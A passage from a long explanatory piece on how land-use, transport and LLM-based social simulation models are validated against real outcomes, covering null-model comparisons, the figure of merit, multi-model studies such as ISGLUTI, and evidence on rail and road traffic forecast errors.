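The model that scatters growth at random still scores 0.956 on totals, even though it uses no information about where people will go. The good model beats the unaltered 2010 counts by only 0.01. The company warns against reading too much into the figure for totals, but it doesn't report what the unaltered 2010 counts would have scored in Kansas City. Without that number, a score of 0.974 isn't evidence that running the model was better than using the 2010 counts unchanged.

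The 0.734 is much better evidence. The company used no corrections for particular places, and its model simulates households moving out, so it can predict decline, unlike models that only add households. After ten simulated years, the model still predicted fairly well which tracts would grow, although critics had long argued that errors in such a detailed model would accumulate until the forecast was useless.

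Correlation, however, does not show whether the predicted changes are the right size. If a model predicted three times the true change in every tract, the correlation would be 1, but its errors would be twice as large as those of a forecast of no change. The Kansas City result therefore needs a second measure, such as the average error in households per tract, reported for both the model and the null model.

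The company also plans to run this benchmark whenever it makes an important change to its models. This is sensible, but each time it picks the version that scores best on the 2020 census, that census becomes a little more like calibration data. After enough rounds, only a new city or a new census would be a real test.

### When no change is the better forecast

Modellers did run the null model for the European Commission's LUISA, which simulates population and land use together in 100-metre cells. In *Integrated Spatial Simulation of Population and Urban Land Use*, Diogo, Jacobs-Crisioni and colleagues (2023) ran LUISA from 1990 to 2015 for the European Union and the United Kingdom, one country at a time, with Belgium and Luxembourg together.

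The modellers made LUISA's task easier in two ways. First, they gave it the actual population and the actual area of each land use for every region, interpolating between the years with data, so it only had to allocate these totals within each region. They did this deliberately, to separate errors about where growth goes from errors about how much there is. Second, they estimated what makes a location attractive in each country, largely from the same 1990 to 2015 maps used in the test. The test was therefore not fully independent, and LUISA would probably do worse on years not used in the estimation.

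The study mainly compared LUISA with the unaltered 1990 map and with a simple model that adds housing in rings around existing towns. On the overall pattern of residential land, LUISA beat the unaltered map in every country, by as much as 18 percentage points in Spain. But the ring model beat LUISA in Czechia, Latvia, Cyprus, Estonia and Malta on a score for placing new housing correctly, with some credit for near misses. Across all countries, counting only exact cells, LUISA found 56% of the land that became residential in cities, 35% in towns and suburbs, and 11% in rural areas. LUISA tends to build compact, well-connected clusters, whereas much of Europe's rural housing is scattered.

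For population, Diogo and colleagues used a score that is, in effect, the share of people the model puts in the right cell. LUISA scored between 75% and 85% in most countries, but in many countries the null model, which was the unaltered 1990 population map, scored higher. LUISA moved too many people from the countryside to accessible towns, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of knowing how much each region had grown. Giving the model the real map of housing instead of its own improved the score by only 0.8 points on average, so misplaced housing was not the main cause of the errors.

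LUISA did beat the null model in several countries that lost population, such as Bulgaria and Latvia. It also outperformed both alternatives when the modellers compared larger areas, above one square kilometre in their examples from the Netherlands and Croatia. These results are useful to an official who needs municipal totals, but give reason for caution about predictions for a particular street. Even the "observed" population was partly an estimate, because no Europe-wide count exists for 100-metre cells and the reference maps spread regional statistics over them.

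### Constants for particular places

Modellers have a quick remedy when a model keeps putting too few people in one district. They add a number to that district's score and raise it until the total comes out right. This number is a location-specific constant. In the formula that UrbanSim uses for household choice, the score of a home would become

V = (weight × access to jobs) + (other weighted features) + constant for the district

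The constant stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a lake view or a good school. Some of these are real and lasting, so a constant is not always a mistake. But the modeller can always find a constant that removes the error, so a perfect fit to the calibration year does not test the rest of the model. UrbanSim's developers call such results misleading, especially when modellers judge the model on the same year they calibrated it to.

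Constants can also weaken a model's response to policy. Suppose a city has two districts with equal numbers of homes, and the hillside district is ten minutes further from jobs than the central one. Households choose the central district 73% of the time and the hillside 27%, which corresponds to a difference of 1 between the districts' scores in the logit formula. One modeller attributes the whole difference to travel time, with a weight of 0.1 per minute. Another uses a weight of 0.02 per minute, which accounts for 0.2, and gives the central district a constant of 0.8 to cover the rest. Both models reproduce the split.

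Now the city considers a rail line that would remove the ten-minute difference. The first model predicts a 50-50 split, while the second predicts 69% to 31% because its constant stays the same. The hillside gains 23 percentage points in the first forecast and 4 in the second, and calibration-year statistics cannot show which forecast is right.

The Delaware Valley Regional Planning Commission, which plans for the Philadelphia region, fitted UPlan, a simpler land-use model, to growth from 1990 to 2000. UPlan divides the land into 50-metre cells and gives each one points for being close to freeway ramps, main roads, stations or similar buildings. It then assigns development to the highest-scoring cells, starting with industry and ending with very low-density housing. The planners supplied each county's growth in population and jobs. They restricted the model to land that had been developed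 by 2000, so it had to predict what type of development went where, but not which land would be developed.

The modelers adjusted the points by trial and error until the results resembled those of 2000. They then added corrections for municipalities where the error exceeded 1,000 people or jobs or 10% of the municipality's total, whichever was larger. About 70% of the possible corrections stayed at zero in the fast-growing suburban counties, and about 45% in the more built-up ones. More corrections could have brought the results very close to the census, but the modelers held back because local policies change.

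After these adjustments, UPlan's average error in growing municipalities was 559 people and 617 jobs. These errors equal 6% of the population and 17% of the jobs in 2000, but 32% of the growth in population and 53% of the growth in jobs. UPlan still did better than a forecast of no growth, which would have missed all of the growth. But the planners judged UPlan on the same year they had tuned it to, so the result is a calibration rather than a validation.

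The corrections matter most when a council uses the model to test a policy. The planners assumed that the local conditions behind the corrections would continue at about the same strength. If a municipality grew slowly in the 1990s because of strict zoning, its negative correction will reduce its simulated growth in every future run, including the run meant to show what happens if the council relaxes the zoning.

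### A matching history and a wrong policy effect

A model without the constants can still attribute growth to the wrong cause. Suppose a suburb has 4,000 homes in 2000. That year, a new bridge shortens the trip to the city centre and a large hospital opens nearby. The suburb gains 100 homes a year, 20 because of the bridge and 80 because of the hospital. The model's equations include travel time but not hospitals.

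The modeller calibrates the model on 2000 to 2005, when the suburb grows by 500 homes to 4,500. In the calibrated model, the bridge accounts for all 500 new homes. The modeller then runs the model from 2005 to 2010, and it passes validation without error because it predicts 5,000 homes, the actual number. A run without the bridge leaves the suburb at 4,000 homes, so the model's estimate of the bridge's effect is 1,000 homes, while the true effect is 200.

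The council builds a second bridge to a suburb with no hospital. It expects 100 new homes a year and plans a school for them, but the suburb gets only 20 a year.

Repeating the backcast for later years would not expose the mistake as long as the bridge and the hospital both stay open. The Utah team's kind of policy test would not expose it either. They changed one input at a time, for example by removing a planned light-rail line, doubling the cost of parking in Salt Lake City or keeping the road network as it was in 1997 until 2030. The model responded in plausible directions, and most strongly to the frozen road network and to a boundary on urban growth, as one would expect. Such tests can catch a model that reacts to nothing or in the wrong direction, but the model with the bridge would pass them because a bridge does attract homes.

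Testing the size of an effect takes data from before and after a policy. *Review of counterfactual land change modeling for causal inference* (2023) examines 13 studies that used models of land change to simulate a past without some policy or event. It recommends a procedure that needs maps from at least four dates:

1. Calibrate the model on the changes between the first and second maps, before the policy.
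2. Predict the third map, also from before the policy, and measure the error.
3. Simulate the fourth date as if the policy had never happened.
4. Compare that simulation with the real fourth map. The difference is the estimated effect.

The estimate is meaningful only if it is larger than the model's error in step 2. If the model was off by 300 homes before any policy existed, a difference of 200 homes afterwards could be model error. The review found that four of the 13 studies mentioned no validation or assessment of uncertainty for their simulated alternative, so their readers could not make this comparison.

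Simulating an area without a particular project or policy can correct a before-and-after comparison. Xiong and colleagues (2018) simulated the area around Hangzhou's international airport as if the airport had not been built. Comparing the simulation with what happened suggested that construction had slowed development in the short term, an effect that before-and-after satellite maps did not show. Denning, McDonald and Christensen (2010) simulated the San Francisco Bay Area without its protected open space. They found that the protection, which opponents blamed for a housing shortage, had little effect on the housing supply, because most of the protected land was steep or badly drained and unlikely to be built on.

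These conclusions depend on the simulated alternative, which can differ greatly between models. Bradley and colleagues (2017) used four modelling frameworks and several calibration periods to produce 21 simulations of deforestation without a protection policy. The predictions varied widely even though the study area and explanatory variables were the same. The review recommends using this kind of ensemble because the spread between versions shows how uncertain the estimated effect is. It also recommends giving more weight to versions that predicted the pre-policy years well.

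Even the four-map procedure would misestimate the effect of the invented bridge. A model calibrated before 2000 might predict the 1990s almost perfectly. It would then simulate the suburb without the bridge or the hospital, and the procedure would count the whole difference between the simulated and actual suburbs as the bridge's effect. The procedure protects against a model that was already inaccurate, but not against a second event that happens at the same time as the policy.

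To separate the bridge's effect from the hospital's, researchers need places that got one without the other. If a similar suburb got a hospital but no bridge and gained 80 homes a year, the bridge's effect looks more like 20. Economists use the same logic in statistical methods for evaluating policies. But there may be no similar suburb, or the new bridge may draw residents away from it, so that its growth no longer shows what would have happened without the bridge. A simulation can represent such spillovers, and a comparison of real places can check the size of the effect it predicts.

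Evidence about the steps in between would also help. Researchers could survey the new residents about where they work and whether they cross the bridge to get there. Only one of the 13 studies traced a whole chain of this kind, from biofuel policies through farmers' choice of crops to the water they used. None used an agent-based model, although such models represent individual decisions and should suit the purpose. One obstacle, according to the review, is the large amount of data they would need to reproduce both the actual map and the actual order of events.

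## Comparing land-change models with the same measures

Modellers usually test their own models with measures they chose, which makes the results hard to compare. UrbanSim's developers reported correlations for Kansas City, LUISA's modellers gave some credit for near misses, and the Philadelphia planners reported average errors per municipality. One project instead scored many land-change models against real maps in the same way, and another ran the same policies through several urban models.

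### Three maps from every team

In 2004 Robert Gilmore Pontius of Clark University invited the builders of land-change models to submit results for a common analysis. These models predict which cells of a map will change use, for example from forest to built land. Seven laboratories sent in 13 applications of nine models, covering places in nine countries. *Comparing the Input, Output, and Validation Maps* (Pontius, Boersma and colleagues, 2008) presents the comparison, and *Lessons and challenges in land change modeling* (Pontius, Castella and colleagues, 2018) reassesses it after years of debate at conferences.

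The models worked in different ways. SLEUTH is a cellular automaton, in which a cell's future depends partly on its neighbours. Other models use statistical regression or machine learning, and one, SAMBA, simulates farmers in the Cho Don district of northern Vietnam as individual agents. For each application, the team submitted three maps:

- the real map at the start date
- the real map at the end date
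- the model's prediction of the end date

Many researchers compare only the last two maps. Varga, Pontius and colleagues, in *Intensity Analysis and the Figure of Merit's Components*, call this a conceptual blunder. Most of the agreement comes from what stayed the same, as with the household totals in Kansas City. With the start map, an analyst can separate the cells that changed from those that didn't.

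### Counting only the change

Comparing the three maps puts every cell into one of five groups.

- A *hit* is a cell that changed in the way the model predicted.
- A *miss* is a cell that changed although the model predicted no change.
- A *false alarm* is a cell that stayed the same although the model predicted a change.
- A *wrong hit* is a cell that changed, as predicted, but to a different use. For example, the model turned a forest cell into farmland and the real cell became housing.
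- A *correct rejection* is a cell that stayed the same, as predicted.

The figure of merit leaves out the correct rejections:

figure of merit = hits / (hits + wrong hits + misses + false alarms)

It is 100% if the predicted and real changes match exactly and zero if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a map has 1,000 cells of forest and 50 of them become built land. A model predicts 50 changes and gets 15 right, so it has 15 hits, 35 misses and 35 false alarms. It classifies 930 cells correctly, or 93%. The null model, which predicts no change, classifies 950 cells correctly, or 95%. The model's figure of merit is 15 / 85, or about 18%.

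The table adds two more models' forecasts for the same map. One model picks 50 cells at random, and the table gives its average result. The other, a cautious model, predicts only nine changes, all of them correct.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Cells correct | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 50 changes, 15 right | 15 | 35 | 35 | 93.0% | 17.6% |
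| 50 changes at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 90.5% | 2.6% |
| 9 changes, all right | 9 | 41 | 0 | 95.9% | 18.0% |

The first model gets fewer cells right than the null model, yet it finds six times as many changed cells as random guessing. The null model is wrong about every cell that changed, so its errors equal the first model's hits, wrong hits and misses combined. The first model's own errors are its misses, wrong hits and false alarms. Both totals include the misses and wrong hits, so a model beats the null model only if its hits outnumber its false alarms. This is a hard test when change is rare, and a model that fails it can still be useful. A forest agency looking for threatened sites might be willing to inspect two safe sites for every endangered one it finds.

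The figure of merit also has a weakness. As the last row of the table shows, it can give almost the same score to models that fail in different ways. The cautious model predicts far too little change, which is *quantity error*. The first model predicts the right amount of change but puts most of it in the wrong places, which is *allocation error*. On a map like this one, where land can change in only one way, quantity error is the difference between misses and false alarms, and allocation error is twice the smaller of the two. The cautious model has 41 cells of quantity error and no allocation error, while the first model has 70 cells of allocation error and no quantity error.

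For this reason, Pontius and colleagues prefer that modellers report all four counts and use the figure of merit only when they have to rank many runs by one number. Which error matters depends on the decision. To estimate carbon emissions from clearing a uniform forest, it is more important to get the total area cleared right than the locations, but choosing a site for a school requires accurate locations.

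The split can also help modellers find the faulty part of a model. Varga and colleagues tested a model of northeast Hungary in which one algorithm sets how much land changes and another decides where. They calibrated it on 2000 to 2006 and checked its simulation of 2006 to 2012. Most of the error was in allocation, so they attributed more of it to the second algorithm.

### How the 13 applications scored

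At the full resolution of the maps, seven of the 13 applications beat the null model. In 12 of the 13, the model made more errors than correct predictions of change, so its figure of merit was below 50%. The exception, a model of forest clearing at Perinet, Madagascar, had the highest figure of merit, but its share of correct cells, 81%, was just below the median.

The Santa Barbara application of SLEUTH had the highest share of correct cells, 97%. Less than 4% of the land there had changed, and the model predicted less than half of that change, so it made about as many errors as a forecast of no change. Cho Don had the lowest share, 54%, mainly because more land changed there than anywhere else in the comparison. Ranking the applications by this measure would largely have ranked the places by how little they changed.

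The same problem affects forecasts of a model's future accuracy. Pontius and Spencer (2005), in *Uncertainty in extrapolations of predictive land-change models*, estimated that a model of central Massachusetts would still classify 90% of cells correctly after 14 years. If only 5% of the land changes in that time, the starting map would still be 95% correct.

Of the factors the team examined, the amount of land that actually changed was most strongly related to predictive accuracy. Every application with a figure of merit below 15% was for a place where less than 10% of the land had changed. Rare events are hard to predict, and a short calibration period provides few examples of them. The 15-category model of the Netherlands, for example, was calibrated over seven years and tested over four.

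Audiences who saw the results usually asked which model was best. The exercise could not determine this, because a model tested in a fast-changing place had an easier task than one tested in Santa Barbara. Each team had also submitted only one version of its output, and different settings could have produced a different map.

In seven of the 13 applications, most errors came from placing change a short distance from where it happened. In the example above, suppose the analyst merges the 1,000 cells into ten blocks of 100 and compares only the predicted and actual numbers of newly built cells in each block. If 25 of the 35 false alarms can each be paired with a different miss in the same block, they cancel out, and the error falls from 70 cells to 20. Pontius and colleagues found that the errors shrank when they compared the applications' maps using cells 64 times as wide as the originals.

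The application to Worcester, Massachusetts, used 30-metre cells, so cells 64 times as wide are about 1.9 kilometres across. Pontius and colleagues knew of nobody in Worcester who needed a forecast accurate to 30 metres, but some people there wanted to know roughly, to within a few kilometres, where the next decade of growth would go if recent trends continued. At that scale the model beat the null model. Part of any improvement from using larger cells is automatic, though, because location error shrinks as cells get larger. When a single cell covers the whole map, only quantity error remains.

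The real maps contain errors too. Map producers often accept up to 15% error, while seven of the 13 places had less than 10% change. Some of the apparent change may therefore be mistakes in one of the maps, and the participating scientists suspected this for the applications in Maroua and Kuala Lumpur and for one in the Netherlands. *Assessing a predictive model of land change using uncertain data* (2010) tests whether map error could account for a model's poor score in central Massachusetts between 1971 and 1999. If the 1999 map is more than 82% accurate, which seems likely, the model was wrong about more land than the map was.

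### Calibration with information from the end date

In seven of the 13 applications, the modellers gave the model the amount of each land use from the real map of the end date, so it had to predict only where the change would happen. Other applications used maps of protected areas drawn after the start date. The SAMBA team interviewed farmers about their practices after the end date.

The modellers had reasons for this. Several models let the user set the totals separately, so a planner can take them from a trend or an economic forecast, and the teams, like LUISA's modellers, wanted to test the placement of change on its own. Some information also exists only for later years. But Pontius and colleagues conclude that such a test can't show how well the model would predict an unknown future, because a real forecaster doesn't know the totals.

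Supplying the totals also biases the comparison with the null model. A model given the correct totals has no quantity error, so its remaining errors must fall to zero as the cells get larger. The null model does not receive the totals and keeps its quantity error at every scale. Beating the null model at a coarse resolution may therefore be a result of having the totals, and may be little evidence that the model's equations are good.

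The Worcester team kept the two periods apart by leaving out digital maps of roads and protected areas, which contained information from after the 1971 start date. The team used only the slope of the land and its surface geology to predict change. A later check suggested that the map of protected areas would have added few hits anyway, because knowing where change was prohibited did little to identify the few places where change was likely.

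### Prediction and understanding

Some modellers at the panel discussions objected to the whole exercise because they build models to understand why land changes, and they thought it paid too much attention to prediction. A model can predict correctly for the wrong reasons, like the invented model that attributed new homes to a bridge when a hospital was the cause. It can also represent the main processes properly and still predict badly, because land change is partly unpredictable. The SAMBA team built its model to explore scenarios with local people and developed separate methods for checking the model's rules.

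Other modellers replied that comparison with real maps helps to separate better explanations from poorer ones. A failed prediction can also be useful, since it may show that the causes of change differed between the calibration and test periods.

The objectors are right that a matching map is weak evidence about causes. Their other point, that a model with the right processes can score poorly through bad luck, is harder to use in a model's defence, because a model with the wrong processes can get the same poor score. Telling the two apart requires another test, such as evidence on how owners decide. A model with a purpose like SAMBA's need not predict exact locations, unless a council uses its map to decide which road to build.

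The modellers also disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted more variables and more complex algorithms. Others thought the models were already too complicated for experts to explain to one another, and that the field had to measure performance properly before anyone could tell whether extra complexity helped. Several participants said they had felt pressured to claim that their models performed well in order to get published. Pontius and colleagues asked journals to judge papers on methods and clarity instead of accuracy. They made all the maps free to download and proposed a shared library of data, models and results, which would need funding and professional credit for contributors.

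### The same policies in several cities

The land-change exercise tested only forecasts, while an earlier study evaluated policies. In 1981 the UK's Transport and Road Research Laboratory set up the International Study Group on Land-Use/Transport Interaction (ISGLUTI), with nine teams of modellers from seven countries. *An International Study to Compare Land-Use/Transport Models and Evaluate Urban Policies* (Webster and Paulley, 1989) describes how the study worked.

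The teams measured policy effects against a base forecast, a 20-year run without any new policy. The list of tests covered about 40 policies, such as free public transport, a new ring road, a green belt, or moving half the factory jobs out of the inner city. Two models were left out of the tests, one because it could not make predictions and the other for lack of resources.

In the first phase, the teams applied their models to the cities they had built them for, which ranged from Amersfoort, with 153,000 people, to Tokyo, with nearly 28 million. The models gave broadly similar results on several points. Jobs responded more to travel costs than homes did. Shops moved more readily than other services, and services more readily than other employment. Particular income groups moved more than the population as a whole.

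But if the Leeds model and the Tokyo model produced different results, the difference could come from the models or the cities. The organisers therefore planned a second phase in which teams would exchange models and data. Teams also ran LILT, the Leeds model, on Dortmund and Tokyo, and MEPLAN, a new version of the Bilbao model, on Dortmund and Leeds. They found moving models between cities harder than expected and completed far fewer tests than they had hoped.

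Dasgupta and Webster (1992), in *Land Use / Transport Interactions*, report the second phase's results, mostly as averages across models and cities. The figures for three policies are percentage changes from the base forecast after 20 years.

| Policy | Car share of trips | Public transport share | Walking share | Greenhouse gases from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares doubled | +3.5 | −17.6 | +13.3 | +1.5 |
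| Free public transport | −5.3 | +32.3 | −18.6 | −1.4 |
| Car running costs quadrupled | −19.8 | +23.9 | +16.1 | −20.8 |

Dasgupta and Webster conclude that changing fares alone has little effect on car use, because people who stop using buses and trains mostly walk instead, and people who start using them mostly used to walk. Raising the cost of driving reduced traffic and emissions more than any other transport policy on average, but its effect varied between cities. Quadrupling car costs cut car travel by about 30% in Leeds and by less than 10% in Tokyo.

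The models also gave different answers about where jobs would go if driving became much more expensive, which matters to city-centre planners. In LILT, jobs moved towards the centres of Leeds and Dortmund, because public transport serves trips from the suburbs to the centre best, while in MEPLAN they moved outwards, closer to people's homes. Dasgupta and Webster found both explanations plausible. Some other differences came directly from how a team had built its model. For example, people in the Amersfoort model reacted strongly to travel costs partly because jobs could not move, so only people could adjust.

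Webster and Paulley could not say whether the stronger or the weaker responses were more realistic. Car costs had never quadrupled in Leeds, so the teams had no real outcome to compare with their predictions. Agreement between the models is evidence that a result doesn't depend on one team's choices, but it is weaker evidence that the result is true, because the models were not independent. The most common technique among them was a generalisation of the gravity model, and the models that used it could share its errors.

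The second phase offered one chance to check forecasts, because new data had arrived for the early years of the simulations, and in some cases almost all of the 20 simulated years had already passed. The teams instead fed the new data into their base forecasts to make them as accurate as possible. This was reasonable for comparing policies, but it meant the data could no longer be used to test the models.

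In a later California project, teams applied three models to the same region, Sacramento, avoiding the problem of different cities. *Comparisons from Sacramento Model Test Bed* compares their results with those of the regional government's usual travel model, which was familiar to officials.

### A shared test for agent societies

An agent society meant to inform policy would have to pass both kinds of test, against real outcomes and on the effects of interventions. An early example of the first kind predates LLM agents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a challenge in which teams simulated activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher et al., 2019) describes a winning team's entry, which used about 3 million agents to predict the events of February 2018 from earlier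 records. An outside laboratory designed the measures.

The team compared six models, including a null model that replayed the previous two weeks with new dates. No model won on every measure, but the most successful overall used agents that each repeated their own user's past habits at the same rate. The null model was among the most accurate at predicting how many people contributed to a project each day. A simulation of an online platform should therefore have to beat both a forecast of no change and a rule that people keep doing what they did last month. Trials with smaller samples of users gave inconsistent and often misleading results.

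Simulations built on language models should also be compared with the same language model answering the question directly. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to forecast the next stages of five real events, including a tariff dispute and a campus controversy. They disguised the names and dates to limit training-data leakage. On their scale, answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 50, and the best language model scored 75.0. MiroFish, which forecasts by running a social simulation, scored 63.1, while the language model inside it scored 63.4 without any simulation. The simulation did not improve the score here, but this was one simulator on one language model, and others may do better. The gap between two language models also reached 21.4 points on one measure for one event, so testing on a single event could mislead as badly as testing a land-change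 model on a single city.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulations predict the direction of an intervention's effect. It turns classic studies of human behaviour into 30 simulated experiments in which agents interact. Each experiment has two or more versions that differ in one factor, such as a penalty or who can see what. The researchers compare the direction of the simulated effect with the direction in the human study, and also ask the language model to predict the direction without a simulation. The best model scored 0.847 when asked directly and 0.453 when it simulated the experiment. Some of the first score may be recall, since the studies are famous, but a planner would still have got better predictions by asking the model directly.

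Zheng and colleagues explain the gap with a small example. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again and try to match. The first person always repeats their first choice. If the second person can't see that choice and also repeats their own, they match half the time. A human who can see it copies it, so they always match. Suppose a simulated second person picks the opposite instead, so they never match. The human and the simulated person both still choose 1 half the time, so they would look identical in a test of individual choices, even though seeing the first person's choice makes the human match more often and the simulated person less often. A shared test therefore has to score what the group does.

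Zheng and colleagues score only the direction of an effect, but officials usually need its size. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) scores effect sizes and keeps the experiment fixed while researchers swap agent designs. *SocioVerse2* does the same for a whole simulation by running a rule-based model and three language models on the same population and environment, a control that ISGLUTI lacked in its first phase.

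One test could combine these pieces. Suppose a social platform changes its feed in one country but not in a similar one.

1. The organisers give every team the records from before the change and keep the later records secret.
2. Each team simulates both countries and submits the results, its prompts and the exact version of its language model.
3. The organisers count hits, misses and false alarms among users who changed their opinions, and compare the simulated difference between the countries with the real one.
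4. They score a forecast of no change, a rule that repeats past habits and a direct question to the same language model in the same way.

The real difference between the countries would be an estimate, since something else may have happened in one of them. Counting hits user by user works only if each agent represents a particular person. If the agents have invented biographies, the organisers can compare only group totals, much as Pontius's team did with larger cells. The organisers would also need to repeat the test on several platforms and policies.

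In ISGLUTI's second phase, teams used the best models they had by then. The Bilbao model had changed so much that its builders had to redo the original forecasts before anyone could compare them. Language models change far more often, so a shared test would need models that the organisers can store and run again.

For agents that represent deployed AI systems, the secret records would have to come from real systems, such as the logs of AI agents trading for customers. The companies that run those systems would have to agree to share the logs.

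Teams would also need a reason to submit results that might be poor. Pontius's participants submitted their maps knowing that no model would be named the best, and 12 of the 13 applications contained more error than correctly predicted change. Organizers of language-model tests usually publish a ranking, which gives a company with a weak simulator good reason not to take part.

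## Official forecasts checked against what happened

Unlike modellers running a backcast, forecasters who publish before an agency decides to build cannot adjust their model to match the outcome. Planners have a long record of these forecasts for roads and railways, because anyone can count vehicles or passengers once a project opens. Many of the forecasts come from travel models, the kind of program that supplies UrbanSim's travel times.

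### Thirty years of rail and road forecasts

The best-known comparison comes from three researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, collected 27 rail and 183 road projects from 14 countries, all completed between 1969 and 1998. For each project they took the forecast that officials had when they decided to build, or the nearest one available, and compared it with traffic in the first year of operation:

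error = (actual traffic − forecast traffic) / forecast traffic

A rail line that officials expected to carry 100,000 passengers a day and that carries 60,000 has an error of −40%.

| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | −51.4% | +9.5% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 28.1 | 44.3 |
| Traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% of projects | 21% of projects |
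| Traffic more than 20% above forecast | none | 28% of projects |

The rail column leaves out two German lines that carried far more passengers than forecast and that Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated as outliers. With them included, the average error is −39.5% and the standard deviation is 52.4 points.

Rail forecasters nearly always erred in the same direction, while road forecasters erred in both, which kept their average error small. But half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, and the small average is little help to a council building a single bypass, because its own forecast could easily be 40% out.

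Forecasting errors of this size are expensive. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual traffic, and the city ended up with platforms too long for its trains and a depot full of idle carriages. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no sign that forecasts had improved over the thirty years they studied.

### A larger and newer sample of roads

Report 934 of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (Erhardt and co-authors, published by the US National Academies in 2020) covers a much larger sample of about 1,300 road projects in six US states and four European countries. Traffic was 5.6% below forecast on average. The average error, ignoring direction, was 17%, and for 90% of projects traffic was between 38% below forecast and 37% above it.

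These forecasts are more accurate than the road forecasts the Danish team studied, and they tend to err in the opposite direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% range implies a standard deviation of about 23 points, roughly half of Flyvbjerg's 44.

The mix of projects probably explains much of the difference in spread. The newer sample includes many routine jobs such as repaving, for which forecasters mostly predict that last year's traffic will continue. That prediction is close to the null model and usually nearly right. This also makes the report's finding that 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a traffic lane less reassuring.

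The change of direction has more to do with when the roads opened. From the 1970s to the 1990s, car ownership was rising and more women were taking jobs, so traffic tended to exceed the forecasts. Roads in the newer sample that opened in the 1990s also carried more traffic than forecast, by 15% on average. But most projects in that sample opened after 2002, many during or after the 2008 recession. Adjusting the traffic counts for unemployment in those years moved the average error from −5.6% to +1.3%.

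Erhardt and co-authors concluded that road forecasts had improved, but warned that the task may just have become easier, because states now build fewer big projects. Neither team had a random sample, since both used projects for which someone had kept the forecast. The newer sample contains no railways, so it provides no evidence against the Danish team's finding about them.

### Wrong inputs, wrong models and kinder backcasts

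A travel model needs a forecast of population, jobs and fuel prices before it can forecast traffic. To separate errors in these inputs from errors in the model, an analyst can rerun the model with the inputs that turned out to be true. If F is the original forecast, R the rerun and A the actual traffic, then

F − A = (F − R) + (R − A)

F − R is the error from the inputs, and R − A is the error from the model. Suppose planners forecast 20,000 vehicles a day (F), the rerun gives 17,000 (R) and the road carries 14,000 (A). The inputs and the model then each account for half of the error.

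Erhardt and co-authors made such corrections for several projects, using reruns or standard estimates of how traffic responds to each input. The table shows the errors for four of these projects.

| Project | Original error | Error after correcting the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston (new roads) | −16% | −10% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |
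| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |

In Cynthiana, planners had badly overestimated the traffic entering from outside the area they modelled. On US-41, the corrections made a good forecast slightly worse, so its errors may have cancelled each other out. The Florida bridge is the most worrying case because its model had reproduced existing traffic reasonably well, yet the forecast missed by 60% and the team could not explain why.

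The team concluded that correcting the inputs removed most of the error in four of five cases. The figures above clearly support this only for Cynthiana, and the report gives conflicting results for the fifth project, a road extension in Ohio.

Forecasters often appeared to assume that current economic conditions would last. In the newer sample, each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year lowered traffic by about 3% relative to the forecast. A road that opened in 2010, when unemployment was 9.5%, would carry about 15% less traffic than an identical road that opened in 2005, when it was 4.5%.

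Danish road forecasters made a more serious version of this mistake. They adjusted their models to the oil crises of the 1970s, when traffic fell for the first time in decades, and treated the decline as a lasting trend. Traffic then grew rapidly, and the average error of their forecasts rose from 3% to 55% in about a decade. The political scientist William Ascher calls this "assumption drag", the continued use of an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

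A backcast measures only R − A when the modeller supplies the true inputs, as LUISA's modellers did with population. A forecast from the same model can have a larger error because the forecaster also has to guess the inputs and anything else that might change before opening day, such as the tolls or the train timetable. Forecasts can also be inflated to help win grants, an incentive that doesn't apply to backcasts.

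Regional travel models are still worth using. Among forecasts whose method was known, those from regional travel models were off by 16.9% on average, compared with 22.2% for those extrapolated from past traffic counts.

### Optimism, slanted forecasts and selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that some road forecasts were too high and others too low, which chance and bad inputs could explain. The rail errors were too one-sided for chance and bad inputs to explain. One possible explanation is optimism, since a team that has spent years on a project may sincerely expect it to succeed. Another is dishonesty, because rail promoters often compete for grants and a high forecast helps them win.

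Flyvbjerg and colleagues gathered explanations for the forecasting errors in 234 projects, partly by asking project managers. For rail, the most common explanation was uncertainty about where passengers would travel, followed by deliberately slanted forecasts. The first was also partly political, because planners often adjusted the expected travel patterns to match policies for promoting rail. For roads, the main explanations were technical. Forecasters had old data on how many trips people make, and cities did not develop according to their land-use plans. Models like UrbanSim are supposed to predict how cities will actually develop.

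Managers' explanations are weak evidence, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit, because for many projects they could not tell whether an explanation came from a manager or a researcher. *Forecasting inaccuracies* (2015) reports interviews and a later survey of people involved in traffic forecasting. The survey also found signs of manipulation and technical problems, and weaker signs of optimism. Traffic counts alone cannot show whether a forecast was optimistic or deliberately manipulated, because both can produce the same number.

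*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the one-sided errors could arise from unbiased forecasts. Suppose ten towns each want a tram that would carry 10,000 passengers a day. Five forecasts are 13,000 and five are 7,000, so the average forecast is right. The government funds only the trams with forecasts above 12,000. Those five carry 23% fewer passengers than forecast. The other five would have carried 43% more than forecast, but nobody finds out because they are never built.

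Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that this apparent bias arises whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead, and that a stricter threshold makes it larger. They also ran simulations on 461 candidates for Sweden's national transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create "forecasts", and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratios of benefits to costs. Plausible amounts of error produced large shortfalls, but choosing by forecast still did much better than choosing at random.

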